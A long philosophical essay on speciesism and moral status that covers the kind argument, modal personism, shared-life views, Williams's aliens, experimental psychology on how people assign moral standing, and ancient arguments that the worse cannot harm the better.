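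The argument starts from the claim that reason, or the capacity for moral judgement, gives a being a higher status. Normal humans have this capacity, so it is part of human nature. Every human shares that nature and therefore has the higher status, including someone whom illness or injury has prevented from ever reasoning. A pig that is just as intelligent as a profoundly disabled human lacks that status, because reason is not part of a pig's nature.

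James Rachels, another American philosopher, rejected this way of arguing. In *Created from Animals* (1990) he defended moral individualism, the view that how an individual may be treated depends on its own characteristics, not its group. If certain characteristics make it wrong to do something to a human, it is also wrong to do it to an animal that has them. Rachels applied this to babies with Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited condition that destroys the nervous system and usually kills in early childhood. He disagreed with the many people who believe that such a baby's life deserves more respect than a chimpanzee's.

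Simpson (2024), in *Ethical Implications of Reflective Equilibrium*, calls moral individualism the most widely held view of moral status. That view leaves open which characteristics determine moral status. Simpson argues that a person's deeds are among them, so terrible acts lower someone's status and saintly acts raise it.

A defender of the kind argument might say that being human is one of a baby's own characteristics. McMahan replies that defenders of the argument already assume the biological features of humans do not matter in themselves. If they did, nobody would need to mention the ability to reason. He also denies that what is typical of a kind is part of the nature of every member. Humans typically have two kidneys, but a surgeon looking for a donor can't treat a man born with one kidney as if he had two.

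McMahan thinks the kind argument appeals to people because it raises the status of disabled humans. He therefore describes a case in which the same reasoning would make someone worse off. Suppose all humans are born with original sin and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them. God creates one woman without original sin, in a country where nobody has heard of Jesus. According to the argument, sinfulness is part of her nature because it is normal for humans, so she deserves hell like everyone else. Most people would expect a just God to consider whether she was actually sinful.

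Someone could reply that belonging to a kind should only raise a being's status. This would protect disabled humans without condemning the woman, but it would need a separate justification, which the kind argument doesn't provide. The kind argument also depends on which animals count as rational. In *The Psychological Speciesism of Humanism*, Figdor questions whether humans still have the unique superiority that such arguments require, given recent research on animal minds.

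### Being able to have been a person

In his 2016 article, Kagan tried to replace species membership with a fact about the individual as the ground of moral standing. As McMahan explains in *On 'Modal Personism'*, if the typical members of a species are persons, meaning self-conscious and at least minimally rational beings, then a member who is not a person could usually have been one. Kagan suggested that this possibility raises the member's status, and he later built the idea into his hierarchy.

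Shelly Kagan used the name modal personism for the view that a being's moral standing depends partly on whether it is, or could have been, a person. He thought this view described most people's beliefs better than speciesism does, but he was not confident that anyone could defend it.

DeGrazia compares such a being to a kicker in American football whose ball bounces off the post. The team may regret this more than a wild miss, but it still scores no points, just as the man who nearly inherited a fortune is no richer.

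He also describes two infants who lack the upper part of the brain and will never be conscious. The first infant's condition was caused by something that went wrong in the womb, and the second's is genetic. If a child with different genes would have been a different child, only the first infant could have been a person, so Kagan's view gives it a higher status. This implies that a doctor should check the cause before deciding how much each infant matters, which is hard to believe.

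McMahan objects that the original proposal covered only those who could have been persons but no longer can be. A healthy newborn falls outside this category because it is not yet a person but may still become one, while an infant born without most of its brain may fall inside it. McMahan finds it impossible to believe that the infant without most of its brain has a higher status than the healthy one.

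Kagan mentioned that he could include everyone who might still become a person. But he also suggested that someone closer to being a person might count for more. A foetus late in pregnancy would then seem to count for more than a severely impaired adult with similar abilities, and a late abortion might be worse than killing the adult. McMahan thinks most people would find this very hard to accept.

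Including potential persons would also let in some animals. Both critics consider what would follow if someone invented a gene therapy like the one imagined for Fido. Every ordinary dog could then become a person, and dogs would have a higher status than humans whose genes ruled out becoming one. The invention would raise the status of dogs without changing any of them.

Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), says that defenders of natural law ethics, which derives moral rules from human nature, have often proposed that people's interests count for more if typical adults of their species are persons, and that critics had already answered them at length. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* doubts that Kagan can explain why possible personhood matters, beyond the intuition that it does. Kagan's view describes something people feel about disability, as Steinbock's "That could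 be me" suggests, but neither she nor Kagan has explained how that feeling could justify a difference in status.

### A shared human life

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a property that all humans have and animals lack. Eva Kittay argues that belonging to the species matters because it means taking part in a form of life, with its own hopes, fears, activities and ways of knowing other people. Cora Diamond holds that a human being is someone with a human life to lead, and that a person who never speaks or reasons still has such a life, even if it is terribly deprived.

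Diamond, whose essays McMahan quotes at length, points to ordinary customs. People hold a funeral for a newborn but not for a puppy. They do not eat their dead, and concern for the dead person's interests doesn't seem to explain why. Children learn what a human being is partly by sitting at a table where people eat animals. Diamond concludes that duties to other humans are part of what people mean by "human being" and do not follow from some fact about what humans are.

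On Diamond's view, humans share more than biology, and nobody has to show that a disabled person has some hidden capacity. The view also leaves room for animals, whom people can see as fellow creatures that live and die as humans do.

McMahan replies that if sharing a life is what counts, the boundary does not follow the species, because some animals share human life more fully than some humans can. He quotes the philosopher George Pitcher, who adopted two stray dogs with his partner and called them "our surrogate children". A guide dog leads its owner safely through traffic and is devoted to him. A human who has never been conscious cannot do either, and someone with severe psychopathy may have almost no capacity for emotional closeness.

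Kittay doubts that anyone can say with certainty that a particular human has only the mental capacities of an animal. Her doubt is a good reason for caution, because people have often underestimated those who could not speak. McMahan thinks it would be surprising if there were no such people, because mental capacities depend on the brain and brains vary so much. Even if he is right, a doctor who isn't sure about a patient should allow for the possibility that the patient understands more than she can show.

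Perhaps disabled people share in human life because others treat them as fellow humans. McMahan points out that if this treatment gives them their status, they would have had a lower status when, not long ago, many societies shut severely disabled people away in grim institutions and forgot about them. The neglect would then have been partly excused by the lower status it caused.

Customs can also be wrong about who belongs. Many earlier societies saw no more reason to respect the corpses of another tribe than those of animals. Diamond might say that modern people have a different concept of a human being, one that does not allow such treatment. But if people once improved their concept of who deserves respect, they might do so again. McMahan adds that people can coherently discuss whether eating a small part of a corpse would be acceptable if it greatly prolonged life. The prohibition on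 eating the dead therefore does not seem to be part of the meaning of "human".

Relationships create duties. Someone who has kept a dog for ten years owes it more than he owes a stray, and parents owe their disabled child care that they do not owe to other children. But these duties depend on particular relationships, so a person with no family or friends would be owed few of them, even though she is one of the people the membership view was supposed to protect.

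### Williams and the well-meaning aliens

According to Steinbock, Williams denied in a 1962 essay that belonging to *Homo sapiens* had any special moral significance in itself. But in *The Human Prejudice*, published after his death, he defended giving people special consideration simply because they are human.

Williams thought critics were wrong to suppose that anyone who puts humans first must believe that humans are more important from the point of view of the universe. He denied that anything is important in that way, because he thought the universe has no point of view. He held that humans are more important to us, which he found unsurprising. If rescuers hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they need no further facts about them before sending help.

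Williams thought that the critics' own standards were no better supported. If being human is not a relevant fact, one can ask why self-awareness is. If the answer is that people value self-awareness, they also care about human beings. If the answer is that the world is simply better for containing self-aware beings, the critics seem to be assuming again that some things matter more from the universe's point of view.

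As a utilitarian, Singer would answer that only suffering ultimately matters. Williams therefore asked what it would be like to feel all the world's suffering as vividly as one's own. He thought it would be unbearable, and that anyone truly guided by it would destroy the planet if they could. In his view, people have to care more about some suffering than the rest to stay sane. But Singer's principle requires people to weigh suffering fairly, which they can do without feeling all of it, just as a health minister can decide how many hospital beds a city needs without grieving for every patient.

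Williams then imagined that aliens arrive who are kind, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, so they propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate, and others would resist with slogans such as "Defend humanity". He thought the resisters would be making an ethical appeal to loyalty to their species. People already act on this loyalty whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. They seldom have to put it into words, because no other species on Earth can appeal to a rival loyalty.

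Williams also considered a harsher possibility, in which the aliens conclude, after careful study, that their part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. He thought that people who had tried to give up the human point of view altogether might agree. At that stage, he wrote, the only question left seems to be "Which side are you on?"

However, a human could resist the aliens without any loyalty to the species. Competent adults may refuse to let anyone else manage their lives. If the same aliens set out to manage or exterminate a peaceful people on a third planet, many humans would object on that people's behalf. Williams's question is harder for a strict utilitarian, who would have no principled reason to resist if she believed the aliens' forecast.

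Williams claimed that loyalty to one's species is a coherent ethical idea, but this doesn't show that it is a good one, since loyalty to a race is coherent too. He allowed that its value is open to argument and acknowledged that lies and violence often accompany group loyalty. He also thought opponents of speciesism often have a point about particular policies toward animals. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Singer and against Julian Savulescu, who complained that Williams underestimated how similar speciesism is to racism and ignored how arbitrary species membership is.

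### Favouring one's own and counting for more

Favouring someone is different from believing that she has a higher status. A father with one dose of medicine may give it to his own daughter rather than to his neighbour's, who is just as ill. He can be partial in this way without thinking that his daughter's life is worth more, and he would expect the neighbour to favour her own daughter. If he thought that the neighbour should also put his daughter first, he would be claiming that she has a higher status.

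McMahan uses Martians to separate moral status from partiality. If profoundly disabled humans have a higher status than pigs, Martians have to respect it too. If disabled humans are only specially related to other humans, Martians have at most an indirect reason to treat them better than pigs, like people's reason to be careful with a neighbour's pet. The argument from kind membership, if it worked, would establish status, while appeals to shared life and loyalty mostly support partiality.

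*Humanism* (2019) defends a position between these two, on which human beings have rights against us that other animals lack. These rights bind every human, even one who feels no loyalty, rather than merely permitting people to favour one another. The claim does not imply that they would bind a Martian. MacLean, in *Is Being Human a Moral Concept?*, likewise rejects the demand that moral reasons be the same for everyone.

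Sharing a species may not even be a good basis for partiality. Most people approve of favouring one's children, condemn favouring one's race and attach no importance to shared membership of the animal kingdom. McMahan thinks species is more like race than like family, because it is purely biological and doesn't require people to know each other or share any values. He grants that loyalty to the species may lead people to take better care of disabled humans. But it also encourages them to treat animals as mere means, and the animals that suffer from this far outnumber the disabled humans who benefit.

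Even legitimate partiality has limits. A father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons and not for the neighbour's daughter's, but he may not take the neighbour's daughter's kidney for his own child. Steinbock similarly says that it is not racist to give special care to members of one's own race, but it is racist to give other people less than one owes them. Partiality could justify feeding a hungry child before a hungry dog, but it could not by itself justify confining a pig or experimenting on a monkey, because favouring one's own does not normally permit harming others. Anyone who defends these practices also has to claim that animals have weaker protection against harm to begin with, which is a claim about status.

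An exchange that Elon Musk described in court in April 2026 shows how easily people confuse the two. Musk, who was suing OpenAI, the AI company he helped found, testified that he had once asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, reported in The Indian Express, Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring about humans more than AI.

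Musk could be partial to humans, caring more about them, while accepting that a future AI system might have the same moral status as a human. Rejecting speciesism does not support the view he attributed to Page. If similar interests deserve equal weight, human interests count as much as those of any machine, and the survival of AI would not make it acceptable to kill all humans.

### If another species reasoned the same way

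Whatever reason humans give for putting themselves above other species, another species might use it against them. Williams's aliens, for example, might defend experiments on humans with arguments that humans have used about pigs.

If the aliens say that their species simply counts for more, humans can say the same about theirs. As claims about status, these contradict each other, and both sides have the same difficulty as Lincoln's slaveholder, because neither has given a reason that the other could not copy.

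The kind argument could settle the dispute, but perhaps not in favour of humans. Suppose that normal adult aliens are as far above normal adult humans in reasoning as humans are above pigs. If status rises with what is normal for a kind, every alien, including one with a brain injury who is less intelligent than a human child, outranks every human. A defender of the argument can avoid this by holding that all kinds above some level of reason are equal. Williams similarly observed that a meat-eater may care about how little animals understand, and not about how far they fall below humans. But the defender must then justify the threshold as well as the appeal to kinds.

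Appeals to shared life do even less to restrain the aliens, who have their own shared customs, which might include eating humans.

Partiality towards one's own species is consistent, because humans and aliens can both favour their own. If aliens rescued their own children from a fire before human children, humans would have no more cause to complain than a father whose neighbour saves her own daughter before his. But if partiality allowed humans to experiment on pigs, it would also allow aliens to experiment on humans.

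Williams would not have been troubled by this. He thought that if aliens proposed to eat us, debating their rights would be crazy and people should defend themselves. That is sensible advice for people who have some chance of winning, but a human already strapped to a table in the aliens' laboratory would need to give them a reason to stop that did not depend on loyalty to humans. She could appeal to her pain, but the same reason would apply to a pig in a human laboratory.

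## What experiments show about how people assign standing

Williams claimed that people treat being human as reason enough to help someone. Psychologists can test such claims by inventing beings whose species, intelligence, capacity for feeling and behaviour vary separately, then asking people which they would save or how wrong it would be to harm them.

Many of these researchers divide mental capacities into agency (in psychology, the ability to think, plan and control oneself) and experience (roughly, sentience). They often report the difference between two averages as Cohen's *d*, which is that difference divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

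### Feeling and thinking

In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing* (2012), the philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery tried to explain why some of their colleagues follow Bentham and others follow Kant. In experiments about imaginary extraterrestrials, they found that people gave a being more standing if it could feel, and also if it had complex thoughts and a complex way of life. They suggested that each tradition had built on one of these cues.

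Sentience seems to be the stronger cue. Bastian Jaeger and Maarten Bosten studied 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines, because most earlier evidence came from North America and Europe. *Attributions of moral standing across six diverse cultures* (2024), an early version of the work, reports that in every country, the standing people gave an entity was most strongly related to how much they thought it could feel. *Psychological Science* published the work in April 2026 as *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*.

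This is a correlation, and people's beliefs about whether a being can feel may partly follow from how they already treat it. Earlier studies found that people are more likely to deny that an animal can suffer if they class it as food rather than a pet, perhaps because this makes them more comfortable eating it.

People also want to protect things that have no mind. Bastian, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects*, asked 98 people how wrong it would be to destroy each of 22 things, on a scale from 1 to 7. The things came in pairs, such as an old forest and a new pine plantation, or an original Picasso and a print of one. The average rating was 5.79 for the things people value for their own sake and 3.64 for their more replaceable counterparts (*d* = 1.87). A difference remained after the researchers controlled for how much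 people thought each thing could suffer and how much its loss would matter to others. But someone can think it wrong to burn a Picasso without thinking this wrongs the painting, so the answers may not all concern moral standing.

### Harmful creatures

In *Cruel nature*, Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) argued that psychologists had concentrated on intelligence and the capacity to suffer and had overlooked harmfulness, meaning a harmful rather than benevolent disposition. They ran four studies in which people judged animals. In the first two, people gave harmful animals less standing, and this effect was independent of the animals' intelligence and capacity to suffer. They concluded that harmfulness matters at least as much as intelligence or the capacity to suffer.

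The third study separated an animal's harmful disposition from its ability to act on it, and found that the disposition, not the ability, lowered its standing. A vicious animal that had lost its teeth would presumably still count for less than a gentle one. The fourth study found that the effect mainly reflected concern for human welfare. The effect is therefore a poor match for the conduct view, which judges a being by how it treats others in general. If people give a wolf lower standing mostly because wolves threaten humans, they are combining conduct with a preference for their own species.

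*Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* reports six studies, most of them about human wrongdoers, in which participants also gave harmful agents less moral standing. Participants thought these agents had less agency, and this lower perceived agency statistically accounted for the loss of standing. In *Cruel nature*, harmfulness lowered an animal's standing whatever its intelligence. Both results could be right, since agency includes self-control, and someone who attacks others may seem to lack self-control without seeming stupid. It is also possible that people first decide that a wrongdoer counts for less and then think less of his mind.

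### Humans against cleverer animals

Lucius Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber developed a questionnaire to measure speciesism. In 2019 they found that people were more willing to help humans than animals, even after allowing for differences in how they rated human and animal minds. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues tested this more directly in *Humans first* (2022) by telling people how capable each being was.

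In one experiment, 250 Americans read about chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans, all equally capable of feeling pain. Some of each species could use a little language and make basic plans, and others could not. Participants then said who should get the only dose of a life-saving medicine. When both the human and the chimpanzee had these abilities, 78.0 percent favoured the human. When only the chimpanzee had them, 66.0 percent still favoured the human and 13.6 percent favoured the chimpanzee.

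In another experiment, 253 Americans imagined that scientists could enhance minds, so that a human or a chimpanzee might have the mental capacities of an animal, an ordinary human or a being more capable than any human.

| | Favoured the human | Thought either choice equally right | Favoured the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human more capable | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Equally capable | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
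| Chimpanzee more capable | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

The average answer leaned towards the human in all three cases, but the effect shrank from *d* = 1.64 when the human was more capable to 0.42 when the chimpanzee was. So species mattered more than intelligence on average, but when the chimpanzee was more capable, the share favouring the human was not reliably more than half, and nearly three in ten people would put the chimpanzee first.

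Many participants also used mental capacity to choose between members of the same species. When the choice was between two chimpanzees, 61.7 percent favoured the more capable one, compared with 51.4 percent when it was between two humans. These results don't refute Kagan's expectation that most people will rank ordinary adults equally, because the gaps in ability were far larger than those between ordinary adults, and participants may have thought that the more capable human had more to lose.

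Caviola and colleagues also tested whether people follow the kind argument, on which a being's status depends on what is normal for its species. They asked 559 Americans to choose between humans and other beings. Some read about extraterrestrials called Atlans who typically had minds like ours, some about Atlans who typically had much simpler minds, and some about monkeys. Each species included a few exceptional individuals, so an Atlan with a simple mind could come from a clever species or a simple one. On the kind argument, this difference in species should matter, but participants favoured humans over Atlans from the clever species 55.1 percent of the time and over Atlans from the simple one 60.2 percent of the time, which was not a significant difference. They favoured humans over monkeys 85.3 percent of the time.

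### Loyalty and higher status

People who save the human first may believe that humans have higher status, or they may only be favoring their own kind. To separate the two explanations, *Humans first* varied the species of the rescuer. In one study, 394 Americans considered a rescuer who could take food either to trapped humans or to trapped chimpanzees of similar ability. When the rescuer was human, 79 percent said it should feed the humans, and when the rescuer was a chimpanzee, 60 percent said it should feed the chimpanzees. Neither explanation alone fits these results, because people who believed only in higher human status would have wanted the chimpanzee to feed the humans too, and people who believed only in loyalty would have produced two figures that were about the same.

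Another 214 Americans considered humans and Atlans with equally advanced minds. Just over half (55.8 percent) said that a human should save a human before an Atlan, and 40.1 percent said that an Atlan should save an Atlan first. Only 13.6 percent said that an Atlan should save the human first, as a belief in humans' higher status would imply. The most common answer was that an Atlan should flip a coin.

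People seem more reluctant to harm an Atlan than a monkey to help a human. In a study of 249 Americans, 63.3 percent would help a human before an Atlan, but only 35.1 percent would actively harm an Atlan to help a human. For monkeys, the figures were 81.8 and 57 percent. Participants rated the typical minds of Atlans and monkeys about equally, so intelligence can't easily explain why they treated the two differently. Caviola and colleagues suspected a bias against beings that people class as animals.

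Caviola et al. (2020) tested Nozick's idea of "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" by asking when people would harm a few animals or humans to save many. People were more willing to harm animals than humans, even when the humans were in a persistent vegetative state and had no mental capacities.

Yet more than a third of the 985 people in three studies by Joshua Rottman, Charlie Crimston and Stylianos Syropoulos valued nature above humans from marginalised or stigmatised groups, according to a summary in National Affairs' *Bad People*. Being human may therefore protect people less when others see them as outsiders.

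### Children and adults

In a 2021 study by Matti Wilks, Caviola, Guy Kahane and Paul Bloom, 622 children and adults chose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs. Most children aged five to nine would save ten dogs over one human, while most adults would save one human over a hundred dogs. The children and adults had similar beliefs about how well humans and animals could think and feel, so those beliefs do not explain the difference.

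Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, tested whether children care less than adults about species or less about intelligence. They told participants about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so, though all of them could feel equally. Participants then chose which of two sinking boats to save. The study included 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, and 94 children and 91 adults in Spain, with the children aged six to ten.

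When the person and the monkey were both clever, adults favoured the person more than children did (*d* = 0.74 in the United States and 0.55 in Spain). When the monkey was cleverer than any human, children in both countries leaned towards saving it, while adults were more evenly divided. The age difference was not significant when Spanish participants chose between one person and five monkeys.

The results for intelligence were less consistent. American adults preferred to save the cleverer of two people, but American children split evenly. In Spain, children favoured the cleverer person about as much as adults did. The study also found no clear sign of the pattern reported in *Humans first*, that people give intelligence more weight in animals than in humans.

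The preference for humans seems to grow stronger with age, at least in Western countries. A 2025 study by Mariola Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues found the same difference between children and adults in Poland. This could mean either that adults have learned a prejudice or that they understand something about human life that young children miss.

### Torture and killing

The relative importance of feeling, thinking and species may depend on the kind of harm. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, asked 149 people in the United States and Canada to compare someone who kills painlessly for fun with someone who tortures victims for fun and then lets them go. Half the participants read about animal victims and half about human ones. On a scale from 1 (torture is much worse) to 7 (killing is much worse), ratings averaged 3.00 for animals and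 4.53 for humans (*d* = 0.79).

A second experiment only partly replicated this. In it, 161 students at the University of Warwick considered eleven animals and eleven kinds of human, including a baby, a bus driver and themselves. They judged torture worse than killing for every animal, but also for seven of the humans. They judged neither clearly worse for an accountant, a chief executive, a doctor or a teacher. Killing still seemed worse, relative to torture, for humans than for animals. Myers and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to imagine a particular person's pain than that of people in general.

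The students judged killing worse relative to torture the more they thought the victim could think and plan, and they judged torture worse the more they thought the victim could feel. This resembles Singer's distinction between killing and causing pain.

In the third experiment, another 163 students compared pairs of victims, some judging which killing was worse and others which torture was worse. Once the researchers controlled for how much the students thought each victim could feel, whether the victim was human did not help predict judgments about torture, but it greatly improved predictions about killing. People might therefore give similar pain nearly equal consideration whether or not the victim is human, while giving human lives extra weight.

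The evidence from this experiment is limited. The only human victim was an unspecified "person". The difference between judgments of killing and torture was small. The questions about feeling also asked whether a victim could experience guilt, compassion and empathy, so an animal needed a fairly sophisticated mind to score highly. Victims that scored high for feeling usually scored high for thinking too, which makes it hard to tell whether sentience alone explained the judgments about torture.

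### Imaginary dilemmas and real choices

The choices in these rescue experiments were imaginary, and people do not always do what they say they would. Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets tested this in 2018 using mice. Some participants believed that five mice in a cage were about to receive an electric shock unless the participant pressed a button that would shock a single mouse in another cage instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Of these participants, 84 percent pressed the button, compared with 66 percent of those who only imagined the choice. People's answers to other imaginary dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed it. The gap between real and imagined choices might be different when a human life is at stake, but it would be unethical to test that.

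Even if people always acted on their stated judgments, those judgments could be wrong. A survey of slaveholders in Jefferson's Virginia might have found wide agreement that enslaved people counted for less, but that would not have been evidence that they did. Experiments can still show when people depart from standards they themselves accept. In *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less* (2016), Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan told participants that an animal was highly intelligent. Participants gave the animal higher moral standing if it was a tapir or an invented creature, but not if it was a pig. Yet when the researchers asked how people ought to respond to such information, participants said it should matter for pigs too.

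## The ancient argument that the worse cannot harm the better

Several ancient philosophers thought that good people could not be harmed by anyone worse than themselves, which is the classical form of the order principle. They knew that bad people rob, torture and kill good ones, so they must have meant something unusual by "harm".

### Socrates at his trial

In 399 BC an Athenian jury tried Socrates for corrupting the young and failing to acknowledge the city's gods. In Plato's account of his speeches, the *Defence of Socrates* (usually called the *Apology*), Socrates tells the jurors that his accusers Meletus and Anytus cannot harm him, because it is "out of the question" for a worse man to harm a better one. Some translators write "not permitted", since the Greek word suggests that divine law forbids it.

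Socrates accepted that his accusers might have him killed, exiled or stripped of his rights as a citizen. They considered these great evils. He thought that trying to kill a man unjustly, as they were doing, was a far greater evil.

In the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates explain what he means by harm, which he did not do before the jury. A young man called Polemarchus has said that justice means helping friends who are good and harming enemies who are bad. Socrates gets him to agree that harming horses makes them worse in the excellence that belongs to horses, and that the same is true of dogs. Harming a human being must therefore make him worse in human excellence, which Polemarchus agrees is justice. So a just man could harm his enemy only by making him less just. But just people cannot use justice to make others unjust, any more than musicians can use music to make people unmusical. Socrates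 concludes that just people harm nobody.

Together, the two passages suggest this argument:

1. To harm a person is to make him worse in the excellence proper to human beings.
2. That excellence is justice.
3. A worse person cannot make a better person less just.
4. Therefore, a worse person cannot harm a better one.

Paul Shorey, who translated this version of the *Republic*, comments that the paradoxes of Socrates and the Stoics follow immediately from treating justice as the whole of human excellence. But the third premise also needs support, and the conversation with Polemarchus doesn't provide it. That conversation is about whether good people harm others, and it leaves open whether bad people can make good people worse.

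Socrates himself seems to have thought that worse people can sometimes harm better ones. While questioning Meletus in the *Defence of Socrates*, he says that bad people harm their closest companions, and he argues that he would never corrupt his companions on purpose because they might then harm him. Perhaps he was only using premises that Meletus accepted. He may also have thought that bad company corrupts only people who are not yet firmly good, in which case the third premise is true only of people who already are firmly good.

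Socrates could claim to be one of them. When the oligarchs known as the Thirty ruled Athens, they ordered him and four other men to arrest Leon of Salamis, whom they wanted to execute. The others went to fetch Leon, but Socrates went home. He thought he might have died for this if the regime had not soon fallen. He said the Thirty gave such orders to involve as many people as possible in their crimes. By his definition of harm, they harmed the four men who obeyed but not him.

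Yet Socrates did not always speak as though injustice were the only evil. After the jury found him guilty, he had to propose an alternative to the death penalty. He rejected prison as one of the things he knew to be bad, though he said that paying a fine he could afford would do him no harm. If prison is bad for a good man, sending him there seems to harm him. Socrates may have meant that it would be wrong to propose a punishment he did not deserve. Or he may have thought prison a small evil compared with injustice, but then a worse man can harm a better one a little. At the end of the trial, however, he told the jurors who had voted to acquit him that nothing can harm a good man, in life or in death.

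### Seneca on strength

Seneca, who also wrote the letter about how masters should treat slaves, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument in *Seneca's Essays Volume I*. As a Stoic, he held that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. In the essay *On Firmness* he writes to his friend Serenus, who is angry that a Roman mob once tore off the statesman Cato's toga, pushed him across the forum and spat on him. Seneca tells Serenus not to worry on Cato's behalf, because nobody can injure or insult a wise man.

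He offers several arguments, and the one closest to the order principle runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever injures something must be stronger than the thing it injures.
2. Wickedness is not stronger than virtue.
3. Only bad people try to injure the good, and the wise man is good.
4. Therefore, nobody can injure the wise man.

This argument has the same fault as the one about the brilliant private and his sergeant, because "stronger" can change its meaning between the premises. If it means better able to do damage, the first premise is plausible but the second is false, since wicked men with swords often overpower virtuous men without them. If it means morally better, the second premise is true but the first is false. Seneca probably meant strength of character. A wicked man's threats may fail to shake a virtuous man's resolve, and in that sense virtue is stronger. But then the first premise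 is plausible only for injuries to a person's resolve, and the argument does not cover injuries to his body.

Seneca considers the objection that Socrates must have received an injury, because the court condemned him unjustly. He replies that someone can do an injury that nobody receives. If a man steals something from someone's country house and leaves it in the owner's town house, he has committed theft, but the owner has lost nothing. A poisoner is guilty even if the food makes his poison harmless, and an attacker is guilty even if his victim's clothing stops the blow. Nobody can receive an injury that hasn't been done, but an injury can be done without anyone receiving it, just as a person can move his feet without running.

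The distinction is sound, and modern law uses it when it punishes attempted murder. But in each of these examples something prevents the damage. The owner still has his property and the diner is still alive. The hemlock killed Socrates, so his case resembles a failed poisoning only if death is not an evil.

Seneca does believe that, and he supplies the missing step elsewhere in the essay. He argues that an injury must bring some evil to the injured person, that the only evil is baseness (moral corruption), and that baseness cannot enter a mind that virtue already occupies. This argument does not need the premise about strength. It depends on the Stoic doctrine that only vice is bad for anyone, so it gives a person who rejects that doctrine no reason to accept the conclusion.

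Seneca did not think rulers were superior to the wise man merely because they had power over him. He says their attacks will fall short, like the arrows a foolish king shot at the sun. In his view, a thing is invulnerable when blows do not hurt it, even if many people strike it. He compares the wise man to a cliff that waves have beaten for ages without leaving a mark.

### Epictetus and the stolen lamp

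The Stoic teacher Epictetus, who had once been a slave, was more explicit about what the better person is better at. In *Of courage*, a chapter of his *Discourses*, he says it is a law of nature and of God that the better always prevails over the worse in whatever it is better at.

Ten men are better than one at chaining people up, killing them and dragging them about, so the ten will win at these things. But if the one man has right principles and the ten do not, they cannot defeat him in that respect. The Athenians could drag the body of Socrates to prison and poison it because they were physically stronger, which Epictetus does not find surprising. When a tyrant threatens to chain him, Epictetus says the threat is only to his hands and feet.

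Epictetus applied the same reasoning when someone stole an iron lamp that he kept beside his household gods. In *Of courage* he explains that the thief got the lamp by being better at staying awake, but in exchange became a thief, lost his virtue and became like a wild beast. Elsewhere in the *Discourses* Epictetus recalls deciding to get an earthenware lamp the next day, and he remarks that people can lose only what they have.

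His answer avoids Seneca's ambiguity but leaves the law with very little content. If the law means only that whoever is better at something will win at it, then it doesn't protect good people from bad people who are better at violence, and a murderer who succeeds because he is better at killing hasn't broken it.

Epictetus also makes two substantive claims, that only the will itself can conquer a person's will and that the thief who stole his lamp made a bad bargain. Many people would agree that becoming a thief is worse than losing a lamp. They may be less sure that a murderer is worse off than his victim, and even if he is, the victim has still lost her life.

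### Augustine's division

Augustine, a North African who later became bishop of Hippo, gives the most complete version of the argument in *On the Free Choice of the Will* (translated by Peter King, 2010). He wrote the first book in 387 or 388, soon after his conversion to Christianity. In the work, he and his friend Evodius discuss why people do evil. Augustine wants to show that people are responsible for their sins, so he has to rule out the possibility that something else forces the mind to serve lust. By lust he means desire that has escaped the control of reason, including greed and ambition.

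His reasoning can be set out in seven steps:

1. Eternal law requires everything to be completely in order, and it gives the mind authority over lust.
2. If the weaker commanded the stronger, things would not be completely in order.
3. Therefore, the mind is stronger than lust.
4. Virtue is stronger than vice, and any mind is stronger than any physical object, so neither a vicious mind nor a body can enslave a virtuous mind to lust.
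5. Another mind of equal virtue will not do so, because it is just. If it tried, it would become vicious and therefore weaker.
6. Anything superior to a virtuous mind is also just, so it will not do so either, even though it has the power.
7. Therefore, only the mind's own will and free choice can make it serve lust.

An inferior is too weak to enslave a virtuous mind, and an equal or superior is too just to do so. Anything that might compel the mind must fall into one of these three groups. Evodius suggests that only God is superior to a wise and rational mind, and Augustine agrees.

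The argument concerns minds and lusts, not the ranking of species. Earlier in the dialogue, Augustine does compare humans with animals, saying that reason explains why people can tame wild beasts and beasts never tame people. But he accepts that many of these animals can kill a human by force or in a surprise attack, so citing him for the claim that a lower species cannot harm a higher one would be a misreading.

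The move from the second step to the third is doubtful. Augustine infers that the mind must be more powerful than desire from the fact that it rightly rules desire. But a ship's captain has the right to command his crew, and if they mutiny they may well be stronger than he is. Augustine's inference follows only if the world is completely in order, and someone who saw the worse overpower the better might conclude that it is not.

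Augustine says that most people are fools, by which he means that their minds do not rule. He explains that their minds gave up control by choice and now suffer for it. Evodius asks how this can be fair to people who were never wise and so had no wisdom to abandon. Augustine replies that their souls may have lived wisely before birth, but he leaves the question open. He then argues that people have a will now and can choose to live rightly. Even if that is true, it does not explain how a child who grew up greedy lost control in the first place. If desire ruled the child before the child was old enough to choose, it did so without the will's consent.

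### Which words the argument needs

These philosophers use "superior" to mean more virtuous. If it meant more intelligent, the principle would be plainly false, since a Roman soldier killed the mathematician Archimedes. It would also be false if "superior" meant higher in rank or more powerful, because a private can shoot a general and a mosquito can give an emperor malaria. On Augustine's scale, a kind person would be superior to the clever visitor who tortured people for amusement, however much the visitor knew, but the visitor could still burn her.

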